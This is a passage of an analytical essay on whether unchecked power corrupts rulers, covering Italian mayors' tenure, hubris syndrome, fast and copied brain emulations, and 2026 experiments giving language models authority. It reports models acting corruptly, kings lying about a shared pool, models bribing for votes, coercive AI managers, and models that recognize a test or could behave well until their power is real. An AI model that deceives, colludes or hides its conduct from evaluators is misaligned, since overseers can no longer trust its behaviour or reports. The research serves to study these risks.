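A questionnaire might detect traits that don't yet show in behaviour, but candidates can easily see which answers look good. The students in Joosten and colleagues' study scored an average of 6.2 out of 7 on moral identity with nothing at stake, and people competing to be the model for a ruler of the world would have a strong incentive to score higher.

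Even a weak test could help a little. Suppose its scores correlate at .2 with good conduct under total power, about as strongly as dominance was related to dishonesty in Kim and Guinote's studies. If scores and conduct both follow a bell curve, picking someone from the best-scoring tenth of candidates would cut the chance of getting one of the worst 5% of rulers from 5% to about 2%.

But Kim and Guinote's correlations come from studies of raffle tickets, puzzles and lockdown rules, and nobody has measured the correlation for unchecked power. It could be zero, or negative if people who are good at hiding what they want did better on the test. Testers could give candidates more power in stages, perhaps letting them run a town and then a country, and drop anyone who behaved badly. But candidates who wanted to rule would have a strong reason to behave well at every stage, because the testers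 could still turn them down.

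## Speed, duration and many copies

Testers who gave a candidate a town and then a country to govern would have to decide how long to watch him. Someone who governs well for four years may not govern well for forty, and a ruler whom nobody could remove might stay much longer than that. Researchers have some evidence about the effects of long tenure on officials, but none about a ruler who thinks far faster than the people he rules.

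### Years in office

Officials who stay in office for a long time usually differ from those who don't, because voters or colleagues chose to keep them. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of time in office. Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017), in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, found two ways around this problem in a study of 28,058 auctions in which Italian towns hired firms for public works between 2000 and 2005. Firms bid by offering a discount on the town's maximum price, so the town pays more when the winning discount is smaller.

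One method compares towns where the mayor narrowly won re-election with towns where he narrowly lost. The other uses a March 1993 reform that limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that had begun before it. Mayors first elected just before the reform could therefore serve one more term than those first elected just after it.

| Effect of one more term | Close elections | 1993 reform |
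|---|---|---|
| Number of bidders | −11.5% | −16.7% |
| Winning discount | −5.7% | −9.9% |
| Chance that the winner comes from the same region | +5% | No clear effect |
| Largest share of contracts going to one firm | +25.6% | +36.7% |

The cost to taxpayers was small. The usual discount was about 13%, and losing a twentieth of it added around €3,400 to an average project of €540,000. The change in who got the work was much larger. The extra money didn't bring faster work either, as each additional term a mayor served added about a month to delays that averaged 178 days.

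Some mayors in the sample could run again and others couldn't, so Coviello and Gagliarducci could separate the effect of long service from the effect of being unable to run again. Mayors who couldn't run again attracted more bidders and gave local firms fewer contracts, which seems to contradict the Brazilian results. But 46% of them went on to win another post in the same town government, so they still had a reason to please voters.

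Coviello and Gagliarducci have no direct evidence of wrongdoing, but they suspect that mayors and builders gradually form corrupt relationships. In a simplified version of their model, a mayor who is willing to collude meets one new firm each term, and a fraction q of firms are willing too. The chance that he has found a partner after T terms is

1 − (1 − q)^T

If a fifth of firms are willing, the chance that the mayor has met a willing one is 20% after one term, 49% after three and 67% after five. So corruption can rise with time in office even if the mayor is no more dishonest at the end than he was at the start.

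The effect looked roughly linear over the years that Coviello and Gagliarducci observed, though only 171 of the 5,481 terms in their sample were a mayor's fourth or later. In a simple comparison of all the mayors, 3.76 more years in office went with a 3.2% smaller discount. If we extend that line, the discount disappears after about 118 years, and after that towns would pay more than their own maximum price, which the auction rules forbid.

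### A disorder of long-serving leaders

Some people think long tenure also changes a leader's personality. In 2009 David Owen, a neurologist and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed a disorder called hubris syndrome, which people acquire by holding power. They based it on the behaviour and medical histories of a century of American presidents and British prime ministers.

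They listed fourteen signs. Nine overlap with the signs of narcissistic, antisocial or histrionic personality disorder. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, gives the other five:

- identifying with the nation so completely that its interests seem the same as one's own
- using the royal "we" or speaking of oneself in the third person
- an unshakable belief that a court would vindicate one
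- restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness
- such confidence in the morality of a broad vision that cost and practicality seem not to matter

A leader has the syndrome if he or she shows at least three of the fourteen symptoms, including one of these five, and developed them only after gaining power. *The Leadership Hubris Epidemic* describes Margaret Thatcher's last period in office as a paradigm case.

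Owen and Davidson relied heavily on biography, and biographers know how events turned out. They may call a leader bold if a risky war succeeded and reckless if it failed. Other illnesses also make the diagnosis harder. According to Hektoen International, Owen saw some hubristic traits in Theodore Roosevelt but thought he had bipolar disorder as well, and found that earlier anxiety and depression complicated Woodrow Wilson's case.

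Researchers have tried to identify hubris syndrome from leaders' speech instead of their biographies. Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022), in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, looked for signs of it in the spontaneous speech of Hungarian prime ministers. Selten cites this study and an earlier one as evidence that affected leaders say "we" unusually often compared with "I". This evidence is weaker because the royal "we" is already one of the signs used to decide who is affected.

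Selten wants psychiatrists to take hubris syndrome seriously, but he admits that nobody has shown they would agree on who has it. The usual test is to have several psychiatrists attend the same interview, but leaders with the syndrome are very unlikely to consent to one. He also knows of no study that systematically followed such leaders over time. The *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome* on Lord David Owen's website quotes the psychiatrist Gerald Russell, who welcomed Owen's work but thought the description might need refining before it entered the official classifications.

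Selten believes that leaders are at very high risk after eight to ten years in power, and he proposes a worldwide ban on holding power for more than eight years. But leaders who last that long have usually won several elections, so success may have changed them more than time did. They may also have been unusually sure of themselves from the start. Selten suggests following promising young politicians from before they gain power, which could help separate these explanations.

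Hektoen International's *Hubris syndrome* reports that the condition mostly went away once leaders left office, but *Power and Autistic Traits* describes recovery as something its proponents assume. If leaders do recover, the syndrome is a reaction to their situation rather than permanent damage, and a ruler who never left office would have no chance to recover.

### A thousand years in one

A human imitation running on faster hardware could have a very long career in a short time. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of emulated brains, the economist Robin Hanson expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times as fast as a person.

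| Time on the calendar | Time for the imitation |
|---|---|
| One minute | 17 hours |
| A supervisor's eight hours of sleep | 11 months |
| One week | 19 years |
| One year | 1,000 years |
| A four-year term | 4,000 years |

A committee that reviewed the imitation's work every week would therefore see it once every nineteen years of the imitation's experience. Selten's eight-year limit, if counted in the imitation's own years, would expire in just under three days. An imitation of a fifty-year-old would pass 122, the greatest age anyone is known to have reached, in less than a month. Nobody knows what a human mind would be like beyond that age, whether or not it held power.

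The effects of power might build up with calendar time, with experienced time or with the number of decisions the holder makes. No study separates these, because in humans they increase together. An experimenter can ask somebody to make more decisions in an hour, but can't make her live through a year in an afternoon. With imitations, the three would no longer increase together. The table shows four ways to spend one calendar year.

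| Who decides | Experienced time | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A person making ten decisions a day | 1 year | 3,650 |
| A fast imitation making ten decisions in each day it experiences | 1,000 years | 3.65 million |
| A fast imitation making ten decisions in each calendar day | 1,000 years | 3,650 |
| A thousand copies at human speed, each making ten decisions a day | 1 year each | 3.65 million in total |

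If decisions cause the damage, the third arrangement is about as safe as a human ruler. If experience causes it, the third arrangement is as bad as the second, and the thousand copies are safer than both.

Different mechanisms probably work on different timescales. The Italian mayors' suspected collusion depended on dealing with builders, who would not answer a faster mayor any sooner, so speed would do little to hasten it. A ruler whose machines built the roads might have nobody to collude with.

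The self-justification that Lois and Riedl found could build up with each decision. If the amount a ruler considered fair rose by 1% every time he took something, it would double after seventy decisions. A person making ten decisions a day would reach that point in a week, and a fast imitation would reach it in ten minutes. The evidence on such drift is mixed and covers very short periods. The stronger punishers in Bonn became more abusive from round to round when they could hide, while Swiss leaders whose power stayed low hardly changed over fifteen decisions.

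Loneliness and boredom would presumably depend on how much time the imitation experiences. If a person takes ten seconds to answer a question, the fast imitation experiences a wait of almost three hours, so it might stop talking to ordinary people altogether. Hanson expects emulated minds to become less flexible with experience and to retire after a subjective century or two. This may not apply to a model trained on a person's behaviour, which would not accumulate long experience if it kept no memory between tasks.

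The outside world would not speed up with the imitation. If the imitation ordered farmers to plant a new crop, it would wait about five hundred years of its own time for a harvest six months away. If the order was a mistake, it could issue thousands more based on the same mistake before the harvest came in. Peng Dehuai wrote to Mao about the failures of the Great Leap Forward more than a year after it began. A ruler as fast as the imitation could have made more than a thousand years' worth of decisions before receiving such a warning.

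People usually learn to manage a dangerous technology slowly, from its accidents. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) points out that airlines took fifty years to cut deaths per kilometre by a factor of about a hundred. It argues that people can't rely on existing institutions alone, because AI systems develop and make decisions so much faster than institutions adapt. A patient AI imitation of a person could use its speed to do a hundred days' worth of thinking about each decision, but it would still have to wait for results, such as a harvest, to find out whether it was right.

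### One person in every office

Engineers could also copy an imitation. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a government could do this with emulations. It would save an emulation when it was rested and keen to work, then start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Before using a saved version, the government could test its loyalty by putting copies through staged situations and inspecting the software. It could then make billions more to fill the army, the civil service and the police, perhaps with one copy for every other resident. Replacing the copies often would stop their values from drifting apart.

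Shulman thinks such a state could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treats Shulman's paper as another argument for a view he had debated, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

People can have the same personality without being loyal to the same cause. If Caligula had replaced his guards with copies of himself, each guard would have wanted to be emperor. Shulman's scheme needs people who would give up their existence for a shared aim. He argues that some people already could, because they care more that someone with their memories and character survives than which copy it is. For them, being deleted at the end of the day would be like forgetting an evening. Employers would prefer such workers because they could replace a tired copy with a rested one at any time.

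Putting one person in every office would remove a protection that even a bad government usually has. Suppose an order is so cruel that one official in twenty would refuse it. If a hundred officials chosen at random receive it, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.95^100

or 99.4%. If all hundred are copies of one randomly chosen official, the chance is 5%. But in that 5% of cases, all of them refuse. At Józefów, about a dozen policemen stepped out and the others carried out the shootings. A battalion of copies would have shot everybody or nobody.

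The same thing happens to ordinary mistakes. Let n advisers each estimate something, with errors of variance 1 (a measure of how widely the errors spread) and a correlation of ρ between any two advisers. The variance of their average error is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

| Correlation between errors | 1 adviser | 9 advisers | 1 billion advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 | Almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
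| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Copies wouldn't always agree, because they would read different documents and have different experiences. But with a correlation of only 0.5 between them, a billion copies would be barely more useful than nine. Their agreement could also mislead a ruler who forgot that they agreed with him because they were copies of him. The Psychologist reports that Owen and Davidson think a leader needs to be able to listen to advisers and to be laughed at, but a ruler surrounded by copies of himself would hear only jokes he could have made himself.

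Copying makes it easier to test a candidate. Testers could lead one copy to believe that it ruled the world, watch how it handled a crisis, delete it, and try a different crisis on a new copy with no memory of the earlier tests. But an intelligent copy might guess that its sudden control of the world was a test, and behave well until it was sure that its power was real. The testers would also have to simulate eight billion people well enough to fool it.

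### Values outside their range

Wei Dai worries that human values, like machine-learning systems, may fail in unfamiliar conditions, whereas the worry so far has been that power changes people in a particular direction. *Human safety problem*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes Dai as saying that a person is "safe" only in the sense of "having passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

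An AI system that faithfully did what people asked could harm them by giving them too much power too quickly. Their moral development might not keep up, and their values might no longer apply or might give more or less random answers. The system could also invent irresistible pleasures. If it searched for whatever its user would find most convincing, it might find a moral argument that was extremely persuasive but wrong.

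Dai gives the example of a computer game in which creatures that seem to be conscious evolve by accident. The player has to decide whether she may switch it off, and whether that would be all right if she saved the game first but never meant to resume it, or if another computer were running identical creatures. Leaving the game on isn't a safe default, because it might be using resources that could do more good elsewhere. A human imitation in power would face such questions immediately, since it would have to decide whether its copies had rights and whether a thousand identical copies should get a thousand votes.

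If Dai is right, extreme power would make conduct harder to predict without necessarily making it worse on average. A person could reach a terrible conclusion while remaining kind, so tests of honesty or empathy would not reveal the danger. Dai argues by analogy, though, and does not measure how far human values can be extended before they fail.

One reply is that people can reason as well as react. Human reasoning evolved among small groups of foragers, yet it copes well with orbital mechanics and contract law. Somebody who notices that a situation is strange can stop and think before acting. But a ruler who reasons badly about what matters may never get feedback as clear as an engineer gets when a rocket explodes. Dai accepts that people might eventually reach correct moral judgements given enough time and friendly company, but suspects that only a few would, and that clever false arguments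 could mislead them on the way.

Another reader had the opposite worry, that reflection is dangerous. A person might conclude from a grand theory that he should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, and have only a gut feeling that he shouldn't. Dai came to think that instinct and reasoning should check each other, while noting that both can be wrong in the same direction. A fast imitation would upset that balance, because it could add a thousand years of reasoning to instincts formed in one ordinary life.

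Other people could also exploit these weaknesses deliberately. Dai thinks manipulation is easier to automate than protection against it. An AI system trying to convert someone can easily check whether it has succeeded, whereas one trying to protect him has to distinguish manipulation from useful criticism. If he avoids manipulation by refusing to listen to anyone, he loses the criticism too.

### Who controls the imitation

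Dai suggests consulting people in better conditions. An emulated person could live with other people in a familiar, supportive virtual world and meet strange new experiences only when ready for them. A powerful AI system could then take its goals from what such people would conclude after long reflection. This could make reflection much safer, but somebody would have to build the virtual world and choose the company. That person could also influence the conclusions, without changing the emulation's code, by choosing which books were available.

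A simpler precaution is to reset the imitation before power can change it. Shulman's short-lived copies would never accumulate a thousand years of experience. But they would still inherit the results of earlier decisions, including enemies and half-finished wars, and would have to rely on records that somebody else kept. Resetting also removes good changes along with bad ones. If a copy came to think a war was wrong, its controller could delete it and start again from a version saved before it had doubts. He could also ask a thousand fresh copies the same question in different words and publish only the answer he liked.

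Another difficulty with running each copy for only an hour is that a copy that will not exist tomorrow has no career to protect and cannot be punished later. Brazil's last-term mayors are in a similar but less extreme position. The copy may still behave well if it cares about its successors or the people it governs. Shulman's self-sacrificing emulations would also act for something beyond themselves, but it would be whatever cause they shared.

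Slowing the imitation to human speed would give other people time to notice what it was doing. The controller would have to be able to enforce the limit and willing to accept slower work. A rival with faster imitations could design weapons or run factories sooner, and Shulman expects such competition to push countries into dropping their restrictions. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon says that emulation is "not a stable resting point", though it might help people build safe AI. On that view, people might need to keep the limit only until they had built something better, but nobody knows how long that would take.

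The imitation could also have no authority and only give advice. People could then reject a bad idea if they understood it. A weekly report from a fast imitation would contain nineteen years of work, and a president who couldn't check it would have to trust it or ignore it. If he always trusted it, the imitation would in effect be governing. If he published only the advice that suited him, the imitation would be giving a respectable person's approval to decisions he had already made.

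All these precautions assume that someone can still overrule the imitation, which would mean it doesn't have unchecked power. If one person controls the reset, the slow setting and the advice that reaches the public, that person has the power instead. They live at human speed and have the same weaknesses as any other ruler.

Shulman suggests a way to divide that control. Two governments that distrust each other could inspect each other using teams of emulations from both sides. Every member could raise the alarm publicly, and regular resets would stop the inspectors from taking secrets home. A similar rule could require several governments to agree before anyone changed or restarted a ruling imitation. If their representatives met weekly, though, the imitation would have to stop between meetings, or it would have nineteen years of its own time to prepare for each one.

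## Language models given authority as a substitute for missing data

Researchers can't give a volunteer power over the whole world, but they can tell a language model that it rules the world and ask what it will do. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of human writing to predict how a text continues. People have written a great deal about power, so a model's answers might show how people would behave with more power than any experiment could give them. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) argues that models make it easy to vary social conditions that are hard to vary with people. In one set of games, the researchers appointed a leader and told only the leader, everyone, or everyone except the leader. They ran 50 games of each kind.

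Several experiments from 2026 gave language models authority. Most varied how the powerful agent got its position or who could check it, but not how much power it had.

### Governments and managers

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) simulated governments in which a language model played every institution, from the treasury to the courts. One type of government concentrated authority in a general secretary and a politburo. Another separated the president, congress and courts, as in the United States. A third had an elected parliament, a constitutional court and an electoral commission. Six models each ran every type of government 8 to 12 times, for 180 runs in all. Another model judged the transcripts in 28,112 segments. The table shows the share of runs in which the judge found at least one clear case of bribery, embezzlement, favouritism or something similar.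 The averages weight each cell equally.

| Model | Concentrated authority | Separated branches | Parliament and constitutional court | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 75% | 42% | 30% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 10% | 60% | 0% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B (Alibaba) | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
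| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Average | 74% | 72% | 57% | |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the type of government mattered more than the model, except where corruption was already near its maximum. That is true of GPT-5 mini and Claude, whose combined corruption rate ranges from 15% to 51% depending on the government. But the two smallest Qwen models weren't at the maximum either, and when they are included, average rates vary more across the four models (23% to 80%) than across the three governments (40% to 61%).

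Rates of corruption also didn't track the amount of oversight. Claude was corrupt far more often with separated branches than with concentrated authority. One possible reason is that the government with separated branches had 28 agents, against 21 and 23 in the others, which gave more chances for one to misbehave. A run contained about 156 segments on average, and a single corrupt segment was enough for the whole run to count as corrupt. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 82% of the judge's findings of corruption, so some clean runs may have counted as corrupt because of one mistake by the judge.

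In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave one agent, the manager, authority over four others. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could put some into a common fund that benefited everybody. The manager could spend 10 tokens on fines and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on a fine took three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave it three. In most versions, the agents elected a manager every five rounds. Six models were used in twelve experiments, with 20 rounds to a game and two to five trials of each setup. The researchers varied how the manager was chosen, whether the job was paid and who could see the punishments. They describe managers who could only punish or only reward, but report no results for different amounts of power.

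When all five agents ran on the same model, they never replaced their first elected manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48 elections. Paying the manager a small salary led more models to privately offer favours for votes. Only Claude and Qwen did so without the salary, but five of the six models did with it, all except GPT-4o.

Contributions depended on both the institution and the model. Grok contributed to the fund 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time with one, while Qwen never contributed without a manager and did so at most 76% of the time with one. When one model managed workers of another, whether the workers contributed depended almost entirely on the workers' model. How much they gave depended partly on the manager, since Claude workers gave 10 tokens each under Qwen and almost 20 under Grok. Seyedin and colleagues ran only two trials of each pairing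 and don't report how much the results varied, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

### Whether the models resemble people

These studies show how certain models behave in certain games. Before using them as evidence about people, researchers have to check that models and people respond to power in the same way. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, made this check for conversation. They had six models play 14 pairs of roles, such as a bishop and a priest or a head chef and a sous chef. The study had only two levels of status and no oversight to vary.

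Among people, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than their subordinates. Four of the six models reproduced this in 576 conversations. In GPT-4.1's conversations, "I" and similar words made up 2.3% of subordinates' words and 1.7% of superiors' words. People of lower status also tend to adapt their style to the other speaker more than people of higher status do, but the models showed no reliable difference in 1,270 conversations.

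All six models were more persuasive when they had the senior role, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. They were also 2.0 to 3.7 points more likely to go along with an unsafe request if it came from a superior. Psychologists have found effects in the same direction in people, but the size may differ. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 participants obeyed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the strongest level. The models complied with a superior's request only 7% to 12% of the time, even though one of the requests was just for a dirty joke. The gaps are also small, given that the measure relies on a judging model that disagreed with human raters about a fifth of the time.

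An instruction removed most of this deference in GPT-5. When Vijjini and colleagues told the model to show no such effects, its compliance with superiors fell from 7.4% to 0.3%. The same instruction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's compliance only from 9.0% to 6.8%. Still, nobody could rid a human subordinate of deference with a sentence, as the researchers nearly did with GPT-5. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar doubt about dictator games, where small changes to the instructions can affect how a model divides the money.

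### A king with three peasants

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) comes closest to a test of increasing power. Four agents, usually all running on the same model, share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes out, plus a quarter of what is left at the end of the round. The remainder then doubles, up to a limit of $120, but if it falls below $12, the pool is permanently lost.

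In the basic game, the agents are equals and can take up to $30 each. In the second version, one agent is a boss, who has the same limit but moves last and sees what the others took. In the third, a king also moves last but can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also tells the peasants how much is in the pool, and can lie. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. For six of the models, the table shows the number of runs, out of five, in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

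| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This looks like a steep dose-response relation. Across all eleven models, survival fell by 35% on average with a boss, 73% with a king and 87% with a king who could lie. Among the six models in the table, the kings who could lie gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds.

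But the ruler didn't always get worse. GPT-5's bosses took an average of 37.3% of what the others had left, and its kings took 37.5%. The behavior of those under them differed much more. Peasants took more than a sustainable share in 64% of their decisions, while a boss's workers did so in 8%. The peasants often wrote in their reasoning that cooperating was pointless when nothing restrained the king. As in many studies of people, the difference between high and low power came partly from how those with low power behaved.

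A ruined pool could reflect poor planning rather than greed. GPT-4o mini's kings took 96% of what remained and destroyed the pool almost at once, so the whole group earned about $42, whereas its agents had earned about $258 each as equals. A selfish king who could plan ahead would have taken a limited amount each round so that the pool could grow back, as Olson's stationary bandit would. When Borah asked the models directly, they chose the sustainable strategy over the quick profit more than 90% of the time, so they seem to have been able to recognize that strategy without following it in the game. GPT-4o's kings did better, but in the run that Borah shows in detail, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share.

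Borah compares the models' first decisions as king with those of 19 people who played king in an earlier experiment. The people took $18.16 on average, GPT-4o took $17.40 and GPT-4o mini took $72.60. GPT-4o's figure is close to the human average, but the people played only once, while the models' first decisions could affect eleven more rounds. Borah also set the models to give their most probable answer every time, so five runs of one model are closer to asking one person five times than to asking five people.

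Borah's king has total control, but only over $120 and three peasants. There seems to be no study yet that raises a model's described authority step by step up to control of the world.

### Why the top of the scale would mislead

If someone ran that study, several distortions would probably grow with the amount of power. After initial training, AI companies reward their models for being helpful and for refusing to do harm. *PowerBench* (2026) tested how models respond to requests that would shift power from one party to another. The models refused to help with a power grab much more often when the target was a society than when it was an individual. Helping someone take power is different from holding it, but similar training could make a model behave better as the empire it is told it rules gets bigger. Bad behavior would then decline at the highest levels of power, as Herd's argument about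 secure rulers predicts, but because of the model's training rather than the ruler's security.

A model may also realise that it is being tested. In *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researchers told some models they were managing a subordinate and others they were working with a peer. All the models not made by Anthropic became highly coercive as managers, but managers were also more likely than peers to suspect a test. A message telling a model that it now controls the Earth is much harder to believe than one telling it to manage a subordinate, which is a fairly ordinary task for an AI system.

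What people write creates the opposite distortion. Novelists and historians write a lot about cruel rulers and very little about rulers who did nothing memorable, so a model told that it has absolute power may act cruelly because stories about such power usually go that way. Borah tested for this by calling the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A", and two models behaved as before, which suggests that the word "king" wasn't causing their behavior. It would be much harder to describe control over all of humanity in words that a model doesn't associate with tyrants.

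Sturm and Antonakis worried that people who write about having power then act as they think powerful people do. A model's behavior may reflect only such expectations. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini says that models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation". Copying could work well for bosses and employees, because people have recorded huge numbers of their conversations. For a ruler whom nobody can remove, a model can copy only fiction and the records of rulers who could be removed.

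A model built to imitate one person would have the same problem. If a schoolteacher had never held power outside her classroom, her letters and messages would contain no examples of her ruling a country. To imitate her as a ruler, the model would have to rely on what other people did or imagined.

Models also have no bodies. They can write that they are afraid of the guards, but no guard can hurt them. They don't get hungry or age, and they have no testosterone. If fear of being killed made real tyrants cruel, a model's behaviour could show only what people have written about frightened tyrants.

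### A more useful experiment

Language models should first be tested at levels of power that people can experience. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) introduced a way to find out which human behaviours a model simulates faithfully and which it distorts, by running the same controlled experiments on models and people. If a model can't match people who have power over three others, its answers about power over eight billion are worthless as evidence about people. Even a model that does match them may be wrong about eight billion, just as the invented Ana and Boris behaved alike with one follower but not with three.

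In one possible experiment, a leader can gain $3 by taking $1 from every follower. Unlike in the Swiss game, each follower's loss stays the same however many followers there are. The experimenter would vary the number of followers (1, 3, 10, 100, a million or eight billion) and the chance that they can remove the leader and cancel her earnings (50%, 10%, 1% or zero). The experimenter would test models on all 24 combinations, and people could play the 16 with up to a hundred followers for real money. To keep this affordable, everyone in a group would decide as if they were the leader, and a draw would pick whose decision counted, so a group of 101 people would provide 101 decisions instead of one.

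The experimenter should also ask the same people to imagine all 24 cases and say what they would do in each. For 16 of these, the experimenter could compare their answers with what they do. For the other eight, a model that matched their answers would reproduce what people expect of themselves, and nobody could check whether those expectations were right.

Researchers should run the game with each model before and after its training in good behaviour, word the instructions in many ways, and measure how often the model identifies the game as a test. If the two versions' results diverge as the described power grows, the training is probably affecting the results at the highest levels of power. The game should also be new, since a model trained on the Swiss results could repeat them without simulating anyone.

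The researchers should publish their predictions before they start. The explanations they would be testing predict different patterns:

| Explanation | With more followers | When the chance of removal falls from 1% to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders behave well because they fear removal | No change | Slightly worse |
| Leaders care less about norms as their power grows | Worse | Worse |
| Leaders treat a crowd as if it were a few people | Little change after the first few | No change |
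| Leaders feel responsible for people who can't respond | No clear prediction | Better |

They could also run the human games with one, three and ten followers, have the models predict what people would do with a hundred, and only then run the games with a hundred. The result could help rule out some ways of extending the curve from the Swiss figures. If the models predicted it no better than a simple formula, there would be no reason to use them for larger numbers. If they did much better, researchers could place some trust in their predictions for a thousand followers, but much less in those for eight billion, where the leader would have no experimenter above her.
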